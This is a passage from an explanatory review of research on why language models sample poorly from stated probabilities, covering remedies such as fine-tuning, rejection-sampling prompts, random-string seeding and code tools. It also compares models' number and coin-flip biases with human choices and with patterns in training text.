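A model can therefore do well on a fair choice and fail on an unequal one. Misaki and Akiba scored models by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is 0 for a perfect match. With scores multiplied by 1,000, Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 2.4 on a fair two-way choice and 109.5 on an unequal one. GPT-4o scored 117.28 on the unequal choice with no variation between runs, which is the score a model would get by always giving the likelier side of a 70–30 split.

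### One percentage point decides the answer

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to output a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, making 100 independent calls for each value of p. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1s 45 percent of the time, it produced them 2 percent of the time. Its frequency of 1s jumped from close to 0 below p = 0.5 to close to 1 above it, instead of matching p. Raising the temperature to 2 made almost no difference. All eight models in the comparison showed the same jump. Yang and Zhang's experiments also included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

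Yang and Zhang also tested whether a preference for a word could persist across the step. With a stated 50–50 split between two words, Gemini chose "sun" over "moon" 98 percent of the time and strongly favoured "human" over "alien" and 1 over 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred "moon". Qwen 3 usually chose whichever word came first. When they lowered the target for the first word from 50 to 49 percent, Gemini gave the other word every time in all 11 pairs. A fall from 98 percent to 3 percent over that one point would require a k of about 180.

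So these preferences work as tie-breakers. They decide nearly every answer when the instruction makes the options equally likely, but have no visible effect when it makes one option even slightly more likely. Fair flips are therefore a limited measure of a preference's strength, since a model that gives tails every time may have only a very weak preference for tails.

The step describes choices among three options less well. Yang and Zhang fixed the probability of 1 at 40 percent, varied the probability of 2 from 0 to 60 percent, and gave the remainder to option 0. A model that always gives the likeliest option would switch from 0 to 1 when the probability of 2 passed 20 percent, and from 1 to 2 when it passed 40 percent. Most models switched to 2 near the predicted point, though Kimi K2 did so less sharply. But when the targets were 50 percent for 0, 40 percent for 1 and 10 percent for 2,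 the share of 0s ranged from none to all, depending on the model. A ten-point lead did not settle the choice here, although a two-point lead had been enough with two options. Yang and Zhang suspect a bias against 0, against the last option listed, or both.

In another prompt, models had to assign a piece of genetic sequence that matched two genes equally well. Earlier pieces had gone to gene A 1,000 times and to gene B 1,500 times. All five models calculated that they should answer A 40 percent of the time, but they almost never chose A. B is a defensible best guess for a single piece, so this is a less clear failure than the coin flip, but the answers still conflict with the strategy in the models' own reasoning.

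Yang and Zhang suggest that reinforcement learning on problems with one correct answer caused or amplified the step, but they did not test checkpoints from before that training. Mistral 7B also apparently became more biased without any reinforcement learning.

### What changes when a model writes a list

Yang and Zhang next asked for two answers in one response. The first answer followed the same step as before. At p = 0.49, it was nearly always 0 and the second answer was nearly always 1. Just above 0.5, the order reversed. Averaged over both positions, the share of 1s at p = 0.49 was about right, but the two answers almost never matched, whereas two independent draws would match about half the time.

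Longer lists brought the average closer to the target. Yang and Zhang scored each curve by four times the area between it and the diagonal, so a faithful model scores 0 and a perfect step scores 1. Gemini's average curve scored 0.50 with two answers per list, 0.25 with three and 0.14 with ten. (The score only makes sense alongside the curve, because a model that ignored the target and always flipped a fair coin would also score 1.)

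The lists were still too regular. With a target of 15 percent, ten independent draws contain no 1s about 20 percent of the time, exactly one 1 about 35 percent, and three or more about 18 percent. Most of the models gave exactly one 1 in far more than 35 percent of their lists. Qwen 3 gave no 1s in 98.8 percent of its lists.

Yang and Zhang conclude that asking for a list and picking one answer from it at random may not work either. But the lists' regularity alone would not make the method fail. If the lists contain the right share of 1s on average, one random pick from each list is a 1 with exactly that probability, however predictable the lists are. The method is limited because that average can be badly wrong, as with Qwen 3, and because something other than the model has to make the pick.

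### A thousand samples from fifteen distributions

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, compared lists and independent draws on a much larger scale. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on 15 distributions at a temperature of 1.0. For each distribution, each model produced 1,000 samples in a single response and another 1,000 in separate calls. Each set of 1,000 passed if a standard test found no significant difference from the target distribution. A perfect sampler would fail only one test in a hundred, so it would pass about 163 of the 165 combinations of model and distribution.

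| Distributions | Passes in one list | Passes in separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, normal, 70–30 coin | 11 of 33 | 1 of 33 |
| Beta, binomial, Poisson, exponential | 1 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Eight others, such as Cauchy and gamma | 6 of 88 | 0 of 88 |

GPT-4o did best with lists, passing 6 of the 15 distributions, and the median model passed one. In separate calls, Llama 4 Scout passed only the 70–30 coin, and the other ten models passed none.

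With 1,000 samples, the tests can detect errors as small as about four percentage points for a coin with a 70 percent target. The errors in separate calls were much larger. Zhao and colleagues measured them with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values would have to move to match the target. For a coin with sides 0 and 1, this is the error in the share of 1s. Five models had a distance of 0.32 from the reference sample. A model that gave 1 every time would be 0.30 from the exact target, and noise in the reference sample could account for the difference, so these five probably gave only 1s.

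The step predicts this result, but a fixed preference for 1 would also produce it, because 1 was the likelier side and no second test reversed the probabilities. Most of Yang and Zhang's models favoured 1 over 0 even at 50–50, but their range of targets rules out a fixed preference as the explanation for their results.

Zhao and colleagues also asked models to choose a person's gender with nearly even probabilities of 49.49 percent male and 50.51 percent female. In separate calls, four of five models answered female at least 96.9 percent of the time, while DeepSeek stayed close to the target. Results were more mixed when the models had to choose gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour together and write an image description. GPT-4o made 75 percent of the people male and DeepSeek 60 percent, although the target was slightly more female. Models therefore do not always favour the more likely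 option, at least when the choice is part of a larger piece of writing.

Zhao and colleagues also claim that accuracy falls steadily as distributions become more complex. Their pass rates don't show this when pooled across models, since the last group in the table had a slightly higher pass rate than the middle one. The Wasserstein distances do rise, but they depend on the scale of the distribution, and values between 0 and 1 can't be as far off as values from a distribution with an average of 5.

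It is also unclear whether asking for more samples makes the results worse in both formats. In lists from DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, the distance fell at first and then rose as the length passed 1,000, possibly because errors built up. Zhao and colleagues report a similar but smaller rise in separate calls, but those calls contain no information about earlier ones, so errors can't build up in the same way. More calls make a fixed bias easier to detect but don't make it larger.

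Models also have trouble writing lists of a requested length. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when asked for 1,024 digits at a time, sometimes wrote more than 10,000. Across repeated runs, the first and second digits were still biased towards certain values, much as single draws are.

### Accurate frequencies without independence

Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, calling sample generation a surprising strength of the larger models. Their prompts listed how often each combination of letters had appeared in a dataset, then asked for new samples from the same distribution. Samples from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini had a smaller total variation distance from the target than samples from Python's random-number generator.

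But beating a random-number generator on this measure is a sign that the samples aren't random. One example prompt gave the counts of 12 combinations in 60 observations and asked for 84 samples. A fair sampler would average a distance of about 0.14 from the target. Multiplying each count by 84/60 and rounding, which involves no randomness, gives a list with a distance of about 0.014.

At least one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, described a method like this. It wrote that it should repeat each combination the right number of times and then shuffle the list, but that it could not shuffle it. Pournemat and colleagues also checked for independence with the Durbin–Watson statistic, which compares neighbouring items. It is about 2 when neighbours are unrelated and close to 0 when they are alike. All six models scored between 0.002 and 0.64.

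The difference in format explains most of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues. When Pournemat and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for one sample per prompt, it strongly favoured the common combinations and rarely gave the rare ones, which is much closer to the failure Zhao and colleagues saw with separate calls.

Format can't explain everything, because most of Zhao and colleagues' lists failed too. Their prompts named a distribution and its parameters, so a model had to work out how many values should fall in each part of the range. Pournemat and colleagues supplied the counts, and all their models did much worse when they had to add some of them up before sampling. Accuracy also fell on a lopsided set of real mushroom data, where the best model's distance was 0.11. A fair sampler would average about 0.07 if the lists again had seven samples per possible combination.

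### Inside the list

Gu and colleagues' study of D-models and E-models shows how a list can have accurate frequencies even when the probabilities for each draw are inaccurate. One prompt asked for several hundred digits from 1 to 9, with 4 at 20 percent and every other digit at 10 percent. The table shows how far the network's probabilities and the finished lists were from this target, converted to total variation distance.

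| Model | Type | Average distance before each number | Distance of finished list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | D | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | D | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | D | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | E | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | E | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Small | E | 0.22 | 0.16 |

D-models (deterministic models) put nearly all the probability on one number at each step, while E-models (exploratory models) stay closer to the requested probabilities throughout. DeepSeek-V3 had one of the most distorted distributions at each step but produced the most accurate list, and Mistral Small showed the reverse. Ranking these six models by their finished lists instead of their step-by-step distributions would move DeepSeek-V3 to first and Mistral Small to last, and leave the other four in the same order. There is no sharp boundary between the two types, since Gemma 2 is closer to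 Qwen2.5 than to Mistral Small.

A model that gives almost all its probability to one number at each step will write almost the same list each time. The list can still have the right frequencies if the favored number changes from step to step. Gu and colleagues tested whether D-models achieve this by raising a number's probability when it has appeared too rarely. The correlation between a number's shortfall and the change in its probability was below 0.1, so they rejected this explanation and suggested that the models follow an overall plan.

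A list written in blocks would fit that result, because in a long run of 1s followed by a long run of 2s, the probability of 1 stays high even after 1 has appeared too often. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model that described repeating each combination in turn, is one of Gu and colleagues' D-models. Yang and Zhang's pairs do look like compensation, but they are much shorter and come from different models.

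When the target was more uneven, with 2 at 70 percent and 1, 3 and 4 at 10 percent each, the models gave 2 too often even in lists, though this was milder than the jump to the likelier option described earlier.

With no target specified, most of the models' lists were nearly uniform, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the models have no significant preference for particular numbers. Lists are a poor test of this because deliberate balancing can hide a preference. Qwen2.5's lists suggest such balancing, since their distance from uniform was less than 0.01, whereas a fair sampler would average about 0.04 with 300 draws from four numbers and more with nine.

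### Training on uniform draws

Changing the sampling settings does not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and several top-p values on GPT-4o and Gemma 3. In separate calls, GPT-4o passed on only one distribution, at the highest temperature, and Gemma 3 passed on none. That temperature also made three of GPT-4o's lists unreadable.

*Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* describes a way to change the network itself. The training minimises

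L = −Σ_y q(y) ln p(y)

where q(y) is the target probability of answer y and p(y) is the model's. The loss is smallest when the two match. The method adjusts small added matrices that amount to less than 0.1 percent of the model's parameters.

For numbers from 1 to 10, training raised the entropy of Gemma's answers from 1.16 to 2.28 nats, Llama 2's from 1.07 to 2.29 and Mistral's from 1.88 to 2.30, the maximum. Before training, none of the models gave all ten numbers in 1,000 draws. The original models would have needed a sampling temperature above 10 to match the trained models' entropy without training.

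After training on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, Llama 2 also gave nearly uniform answers when prompts were reworded or used new ranges such as 1 to 45. On ranges that started higher, such as 154 to 204, its answers were still much more varied than before training. The researchers then took six kinds of task, including names, fruits, dates and occupations, and trained the models on five at a time, testing them on the sixth. Answers to the sixth became more varied in all three models, although those for fruits and African countries remained much less varied than after direct training.

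This suggests that the bias is more likely a habit than an inability. If a small change to the weights makes a model choose numbers evenly and also vary its choice of fruit, the network was probably already capable of flat distributions. The training could instead have created the skill, but that skill would have had to transfer to quite different tasks. The base checkpoints' flatter distributions also fit the habit explanation.

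All six tasks reward variety, so the trained models may have transferred only a general tendency to spread out their answers. Asking them for a 90–10 split would show whether they had learned to follow a target or only to even out their answers. Some networks do seem able to follow an unequal target in a single step, since one tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B came within 0.02 of a 70–30 split in Jang and colleagues' tests.

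### Rejection sampling in words

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt rather than the model's weights. They first measured ordinary sampling on 101 target probabilities for a coin, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with 100 calls for each. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and observed shares. A perfect sampler would score about 3 because of noise, and a model that always gave the more likely side would score 25.

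Llama 3.1 70B scored 25.4 when the prompt gave only the probability of 1, and 12.5 with its best wording, which gave both probabilities. But the best wording differed between models, and asking for longer reasoning did not reliably help.

The alternative method adapts rejection sampling, a standard technique for turning samples from one distribution into samples from another. An ordinary program flips a fair coin and puts the result in the prompt, and the model accepts or rejects it. For a target of 30 percent 1s, the model should accept every 0 and three of every seven 1s. Out of 14 flips with seven of each, that leaves seven 0s and three 1s, so 30 percent of the accepted flips are 1s.

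Averaged over four wordings, Llama's score fell from 19.8 with ordinary sampling to 6.1. The improvement held for each wording, though all four describe a choice between 0 and 1.

Some of that gain comes from the outside coin. Suppose the model always made the more likely decision, accepting a 1 whenever it should accept more than half of them. The output would be all 0s for targets below one third, an even split for targets between one third and two thirds, and all 1s for targets above two thirds. The score would be about 14, much better than the 25 for a step, without the model adding any randomness of its own. Llama's score of 6.1 is even better, so its decisions to accept or reject must have varied in roughly the right way.

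The result is evidence that Llama has some ability to vary its answers with a stated probability. It still had to make a weighted random choice, and it did so more accurately when asked whether to accept a sample than when asked to give a number. This suggests a problem with the form of the request. The evidence is weaker than the training result because the program supplied part of the randomness.

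### Starting from a random string

Misaki and Akiba prompt the model to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer, so their method needs no outside randomness. For example, a model can add up the numerical codes of the characters, divide the total by the number of options, and use the remainder to pick one.

The string does not have to be very random. Suppose a model picks characters with odd codes 70 percent of the time, and whether the total is odd or even decides a coin flip. If the characters are independent, the coin's distance from fair after n characters is

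½ × (2 × 0.2)^n

since each character is 0.2 away from an even split. One character leaves a distance of 0.2, five leave 0.005 and ten leave about 0.00005. Real characters are not independent, but Misaki and Akiba also prove that a suitable mixing rule can cope with some dependence. The method would fail if the model wrote the same string in every call.

The table shows the scores on unequal targets, again multiplied by 1,000.

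| Model | Two options, plain | Two options, string | Nine options, plain | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| o4-mini-high | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |

One general instruction worked for choices between two, three and nine options. It also helped a model play rock-paper-scissors against programs that exploit patterns. With a small change, it made answers to open-ended questions more varied. On a fair two-way choice, it improved the results of four of the five models, and the fifth, QwQ-32B, was already close to even.

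In Coronado-Blázquez's tests, DeepSeek-R1 invented coin flips and dates, but this did not make it much less predictable, probably because it could still reject any number that didn't look random enough. Calculating the number from a string the model has already written leaves it less room to return to a favourite.

These results show that the models can sample from a stated distribution when they use this method, with the same weights and no randomness beyond their own sampler. They fail when the network has to turn "30 percent" directly into a 30 percent probability for the next word. The method requires accurate arithmetic over several steps, so much smaller models may not be able to use it.

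### Calling an external generator

The most dependable correction is to have the model write code that calls a random-number generator, and then run it. Yang and Zhang report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right frequencies this way in their web interfaces, but the paper doesn't show the data. When Pournemat and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a code interpreter for the related task of identifying the most common of 54 combinations in a list of raw observations, its accuracy rose from 28 to 97 percent. Although this task tested counting rather than sampling, the result shows how much a tool can help when a model understands a task but can't do it reliably in text.

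A random number generator works in any format where the model can express the distribution in code, so the gain should carry over widely. Results obtained with a generator don't show whether the original bias was a habit or an inability, because the network no longer makes the draw. The generator also helps only if the model uses it. In the gene task, the models had already worked out the correct 40–60 split but then chose an answer themselves.

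## Comparison with human choices and with training text

If models learned their number biases from human writing, those biases should resemble people's. They are often in the same direction, since people also favour 7, lean slightly towards odd numbers and tend to start imaginary coin sequences with heads. But the biases of instruction-tuned models are usually much stronger than people's. A number's frequency in ordinary text is a poor predictor of how often models pick it.

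### Why people choose 7

The best-known human study is *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices* (1976), by the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka. They asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Ansari reports that the widely quoted figure of 28.4 percent choosing 7 comes from pooling these answers with three earlier studies, for a total of 1,770 people. The passers-by were supposed to answer spontaneously rather than randomly, so an uneven spread of answers was not an error.

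The writer Ian Leslie describes two variations on the experiment. When the range was 6 to 15, which also contains ten numbers, only 17 percent of people chose 7. About the same share chose it when the range was 0 to 9 but the experimenter casually added "like 7". If people simply liked 7, neither change should have mattered much. Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people look for an answer that will seem spontaneous, which 7 no longer does once somebody has suggested it. But 17 percent is still well above an even share of 10 percent, so some people may also like the number itself.

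Their explanation of why 7 seems spontaneous works by elimination. The numbers 0 and 1 are at the end of the range, 5 is a traditional midpoint, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are even, and 3 and 9 are multiples of 3, which leaves only 7. Ansari notes that they offered this as a conjecture.

The conjecture works less well on larger numbers. Of 166 people who chose a number from 20 to 29, 27.7 percent chose 27, almost the same share as chose 7 among the single digits. But 27 is a multiple of 3, and applying the eliminations to the whole number would leave only 23. People may have looked only at the last digit, or liked 27 for some other reason.

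In a third range, 70 to 79, only 15.5 percent of 139 people chose 77. Chance would produce a gap that large between the two groups about one time in a hundred. Kubovy and Psotka thought 77 looked too trite and obvious, which fits the idea that people judge how an answer will look.

Other groups of people also prefer 7. IFLScience's *Is the blue seven phenomenon real?* describes a 1972 study in which 533 schoolchildren wrote down a number from 0 to 9 and a colour. 7 and blue were by far the most common answers. Researchers found similar results among university students in Kenya in 1976 and in Australia in 1978. Coronado-Blázquez also cites an informal poll of about 9,000 American college students, who strongly preferred 7 when choosing a number from 1 to 10. *A short note on number preference* argues for combining the cognitive explanation with a cultural one.

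Culture can affect which numbers people like. *Number preferences in lotteries* (Wang, Potter van Loon and colleagues, 2016) cites research on Chinese culture in which licence plates with an 8 sold for relatively high prices and plates with a 4 for relatively low ones. This liking for 8 may not explain why Llama 3.1 preferred 8 when asked in Chinese, since the same model also preferred 8 in Russian, and DeepSeek-R1 preferred 5 in Chinese. Licence plate prices also reflect which numbers people like, which may differ from the numbers they would give when asked for a random one.

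### Small numbers, birthdays and lottery tickets

People's biases depend on the task. *Not all numbers are equal* (Towse, Loetscher and Brugger, 2014) analysed experiments in which people had to produce random sequences of numbers. Adults preferred small numbers on the ranges 1 to 6 and 1 to 10, but children, mostly aged 8 to 11, preferred relatively large numbers on the range 1 to 10.

Wang and colleagues had much larger samples, from two Dutch lottery games. In the first, players chose six numbers from 1 to 45, and the data contain 5.1 million combinations. In the second, a casino promotion, players chose four numbers from 0 to 36 and entered about 569,000 combinations. Players preferred small numbers in both games. In the first game, the number 11 appeared in 16.5 percent of combinations and 7 in 16.3 percent, compared with the 13.3 percent expected from random choice. In the casino game,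 7 was the most popular number, with 4.19 percent of choices compared with the expected 2.70 percent.

Part of people's preference for small numbers comes from birthdays. Players of the first game included the day of the month they were born on in 21 percent of their combinations, and they also picked their birth month and age more often than chance would predict. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes proposed using a birthday, but it had to invent one. Models rarely give numbers below 20 on the range 1 to 100, so they don't seem to have picked up this habit from people, or at least not the preference for small numbers it produces.

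Coronado-Blázquez writes that people are biased towards larger numbers, like most of the models he tested on the range 1 to 100, but he found no study of this bias in people. The lotteries and the adult sequences show a bias towards smaller numbers. The bias may differ when people choose a single number, since 7, a common choice, is above the middle of the range 0 to 9.

Lottery tickets are also an imperfect guide to what people consider random, because players can choose numbers they like. In a survey by the research blog Data Colada, the random numbers people gave averaged 46.9 and their favourite numbers averaged 30.7. The two sets of answers were moderately correlated (0.48).

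The blog suggests that people's PINs mix both kinds of choice. Leaked PINs contain many numbers below 32, which could be birthdays, and many repeated numbers. Researchers could look for the same patterns in PINs that models generate.

### A shared favourite with a different strength

The table compares people with Ansari's base and tuned checkpoints. In the first two rows, the human figures come from the pooled surveys on the range 0 to 9, and the model figures are for the range 1 to 10. In the last two rows, the human figures come from the lotteries, and the model figures give the span of the medians for the ranges 1 to 20, 1 to 30 and 1 to 100.

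| Measure | People | Base checkpoints | Tuned checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite of ten numbers | 7 | 7 in 11 of 16 conditions | 7 in 28 of 33 conditions |
| Distance from uniform | at least 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Odd numbers relative to even | 1.03 and 1.05 | 1.01 to 1.16 | 1.24 to 2.09 |
| Multiples of 10 relative to a fair share | 0.95 and 0.92 | 0.92 to 1.12 | 0.00 to 0.12 |

On all of these measures, people look more like the base checkpoints than the tuned ones. A base checkpoint with a distance of 0.19 can give 7 a probability of at most 0.29, which is very close to the human share. This pattern would result if pre-training taught models to imitate people's choices and post-training then exaggerated them. The comparison is rough, though, because two distributions can be equally far from uniform and still favour different numbers.

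Tuned commercial models show the same exaggeration. Leslie cites a test by the consultancy Springboards, which asked three models for a random number from 1 to 10 a hundred times each. GPT gave 7 in 92 calls, Claude in 90 and Gemini in all 100. A model that had learned the human rate of 28.4 percent for 7 exactly, with the other nine numbers equally common, would need a temperature of about 0.29 to give 7 in 90 percent of calls. Imitation of human choices can explain why these models favour 7, but not why they choose it so consistently.

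A shared favourite is also weak evidence that models use the same strategy as people. A model could learn that 7 usually follows a request for a random number without learning to avoid obvious answers. Asking for a number from 6 to 15 would help separate the two possibilities. A model that had only memorised the answer should keep choosing 7, while one that shared the human strategy should choose it much less often. Most tests of models have used ranges that start at 0 or 1, so they can't distinguish between the two.

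### Endpoints, midpoints and odd numbers

Avoiding the endpoints is part of the human strategy that Kubovy and Psotka proposed, and Ansari's models fit it well. The direct evidence that people avoid endpoints on longer ranges is weaker. Lottery players avoided numbers at the edges of the form, but the least popular numbers from 1 to 45 were 37 and 38, and the least popular from 0 to 36 were 34 and 35. Players therefore avoided large numbers in general more than the last number.

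Most models prefer 3 on the range 1 to 5 and treat numbers near the middle of longer ranges much like any others, so they do not show the avoidance of the midpoint proposed for people. Coronado-Blázquez says that people also choose 3 or 4 on the range 1 to 5, which would make the preference for 3 common to people and models. He cites the study by Towse and colleagues, but its main result for adults, on slightly longer ranges, was a preference for small numbers. The evidence on whether people avoid midpoints is therefore unclear.

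People seem to prefer odd numbers slightly. In the first lottery, the average odd number appeared in 13.5 percent of combinations and the average even number in 13.1 percent. The casino figures were 2.77 and 2.63 percent of choices. Tuned models also favor odd numbers on the range 1 to 100, but their median odd-to-even ratio of 2.09 is far larger than either human ratio.

It is harder to tell whether people prefer primes. Coronado-Blázquez suggests that primes seem more random, and says that his models' favourites were all prime, but one of them was 4, which is not. In the casino game, the average odd prime received 3.14 percent of choices and the average odd non-prime 2.32 percent. But players saw the numbers in three columns, as on a roulette table, and were attracted to the centre. Five of the ten odd primes from 1 to 36 are in the middle column, but only one of the eight odd non-primes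 is. The primes are also smaller on average. Position and size could therefore explain much of the apparent preference.

### Making up coin flips

People who invent coin flips switch between heads and tails too often. Van Koevering and Kleinberg put the rate at about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for a fair coin. Most of the models they tested averaged about five switches in eight flips, or 71 percent of the seven opportunities. Like people, the models also produced too few long runs of the same side.

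Frequent switching makes a sequence easier to predict. For a fair coin, the best forecast of the next flip is a probability of one half, which has an average squared error of 0.25. If a sequence switches at rate a and has no other pattern, the lowest possible error is a(1 − a), which is 0.24 at 60 percent and 0.21 at 71 percent. The best predictions of human sequences had an error slightly above 0.24. Most of the models' sequences were more predictable, with lower errors.

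Among real lottery players, frequent players avoided numbers that had won recent draws, while infrequent players favored them. Tuned Llama models similarly avoided repeats in lists of ten numbers. So both people and models tend to avoid repeats, but models often do so more strongly.

People and language models may switch between heads and tails too often for different reasons. Llama 3 switched 65 percent of the time when it wrote its flips with spaces between them, but only 38 percent of the time when it wrote them as an unbroken string, well below the 50 percent expected of a fair coin. A strategy of avoiding long runs should not depend on spacing.

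The first flip allows a closer comparison, because researchers have varied the order of the options for both people and models. Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite an experiment by Bar-Hillel, Peer and Acquisti (2014) in which 87 percent of people started with heads when the instructions mentioned heads first, and 67 percent when they mentioned tails first. The lean towards the word "heads" is therefore 0.27 (the average of the two shares minus 0.5), and the lean towards the first option is 0.10 (half the difference between them). The table applies the same calculation to models that wrote sequences of 20 flips at a temperature of 1.5.

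| | Lean towards heads | Lean towards the first option |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.19 | −0.22 |

All six models leaned towards heads, but most did not share people's preference for the first option. Llama 3 and Qwen favoured the second. The smaller differences may be noise, since many replies were unusable at this temperature.

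Van Koevering and Kleinberg suggest that the models' preference comes from the fixed phrase "heads or tails", which people rarely say the other way round. That might explain the preference in these older models, but it does not explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave only tails when asked in English for a single flip.

### Do people avoid round numbers?

Ansari found no evidence in the studies he cites that people, like models, avoid round numbers. Coronado-Blázquez, however, cites an informal survey of about 200,000 people in which multiples of 10 were the least popular answers from 1 to 100.

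These statements are compatible, because the ranges that Ansari reports from the 1976 study could not have revealed the effect. In the ranges 0 to 9, 20 to 29 and 70 to 79, the only multiple of 10 is the first number, so anyone who avoided it might have been avoiding an endpoint. The range 6 to 15 has 10 near its middle, but Leslie gives only the share of people who chose 7.

The survey was for *Why is this number everywhere?*, a video by Veritasium, a popular science channel on YouTube. It was large enough that chance is a minor problem. A number with a true share of 1 percent would receive about 2,000 answers, and the count would rarely be off by more than 100. But a large sample does not correct for who chose to take part, and people who watch science videos may know more than most about "random" numbers.

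The ranking of the favourites also depends on which answers count. According to a summary on the website TubeGraph, the video excluded 1 and 100 because the question had put them in people's minds, and 42 and 69 because many people do not consider them truly random. The numbers that then stood out were 7, 37, 73 and 77. Upworthy's *Pick a random number between 100. You probably chose 37* reports that people choose 37 most reliably, but in a separate Reddit poll of 1,380 people, 37 came second to 69. In the first Dutch lottery, 37 was the least popular number.

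The exclusions matter less for the lowest-ranked numbers. Removing 1, 42 and 69 cannot explain why people avoided 30 or 90, and Ansari also excluded endpoints such as 100 when he measured round-number avoidance. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that respondents avoided multiples of 10, but without the share for each number it does not show how strongly. Having to set aside 1 and 100 also suggests that quite a few people chose them, whereas tuned models almost never do.

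Wang and colleagues provide better evidence in a peer-reviewed study with exact figures. They compared multiples of 10 with other even numbers, so a preference for odd numbers could not affect the result. In the first lottery, multiples of 10 appeared in 12.7 percent of combinations and other even numbers in 13.2 percent. The corresponding casino figures were 2.48 and 2.68 percent of choices.

Players chose multiples of 10 less often than a fair share, by about 4 percent in the lottery and 7 percent in the casino game. The lottery figure may be too low, because the lottery's website offered a computer-generated combination by default and the data do not show who accepted it. The casino game had no such option. Tuned checkpoints gave multiples of 10 about 94 percent less often than a fair share on the range 1 to 30, a much larger effect than in either game.

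Wang and colleagues note that people usually prefer round numbers outside lotteries, and they suggest that lottery players avoid them because other numbers look more random. In *Psychophysical study of numbers*, Baird and Noma (1975) asked people for numbers they thought others would give, and multiples of 10 and 100 were among the most common answers.

People also avoid round numbers, at least when they are trying to look random, but only tuned models avoid them almost entirely. Imitation of people could plausibly explain the direction of the bias, but base checkpoints show little or no avoidance, so pre-training text cannot be the whole explanation.

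### Common numbers are not common answers

The simplest explanation based on text is that models give the numbers they have seen most often. Coronado-Blázquez tested this idea against Benford's law, which describes the first digits of numbers in many collections of data. The share of numbers that begin with digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which is 30.1 percent for 1 and only 5.8 percent for 7. A model that followed these frequencies would answer 1 about five times as often as 7. His models almost never answered 1, except in Japanese.

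Benford's law is only a rough guide to how often the number 1 occurs in text, because it covers first digits and so treats the 1 in 1984 the same as a 1 on its own. But the prediction is so far off that a more exact count is unlikely to make it fit. Base checkpoints also give 1 much less often than a uniform draw would, which is evidence against the idea that models mainly underuse numbers that are rare in writing.

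The frequency of numbers in ordinary text could still have a weaker influence. Base checkpoints gave numbers ending in 5 somewhat more often than a uniform random choice would, and their most common favourite on the range 1 to 100 was 50. People often use round numbers in writing, so these preferences may come from ordinary text and disappear after tuning.

A more plausible explanation is that the bias comes from text in which someone picks a random number. A model trained to predict text should learn which numbers are common in that context, even if others are more common overall. Leslie says that 7 is more frequent than other numbers in such text, which seems likely, but he gives no counts. A proper test would be to find requests for a random number in an open collection of training text, count the answers separately for each range, and compare them with the answers of a base checkpoint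 trained on the same collection.

This explanation also has to account for why some human favourites are missing among the models' favourites. On the range 1 to 100, the most common favourite of tuned models was 42, which is famous from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The number 69 came first in the Reddit poll but led in few if any of Ansari's base or tuned conditions. Developers might discourage 69 during post-training because of its sexual meaning, but that would not explain why it isn't a common favourite among base checkpoints.

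### Searching for coin flips in training text

Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched for sequences of at least ten coin flips, written with the letters H and T, in 500,000 documents each from Wikipedia and C4, a large collection of web pages. They found none. In 115,000 documents from a statistics question-and-answer site, they found 13 genuine examples with a total of 161 flips.

Finding no such sequences in 500,000 documents is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per million documents, or about 1,800 in a collection of 300 million. Examples that spell out "heads" and "tails" would add to the total.

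However, the letter patterns in the text also don't explain why the models switched too often. Across six collections, an H was followed by another H between 62 and 81 percent of the time, mostly in computer code and logs. If the models had copied these patterns, they would have repeated themselves too often.

The same mismatch appeared when models assigned patients at random to treatment or control. Llama 3.1 switched between the two groups 80 percent of the time, but sequences of two outcomes in clinical text switched only about 33 percent of the time. The models also did not seem to be reciting memorised sequences. When they were given the start of one of their own sequences and had to continue it, the new flips matched the original ones only about half the time, as expected by chance.

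These results make direct copying unlikely, but a broader kind of imitation is still possible. A model could learn from stories, textbooks and articles about human error that random sequences are supposed to look mixed, then apply that idea to both coins and patients. Counting letter sequences cannot test whether this happens.

Models may prefer heads simply because the word appears more often than "tails" in their training data. *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, by Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, cites research by Gupta and colleagues that found this difference. It also affects how models split the words, since tokenizers usually give frequent strings their own tokens, and "heads" was a single token while "tails" was several. However, "heads" has many uses unrelated to coins, so its total frequency is only indirect evidence about how people report coin flips.

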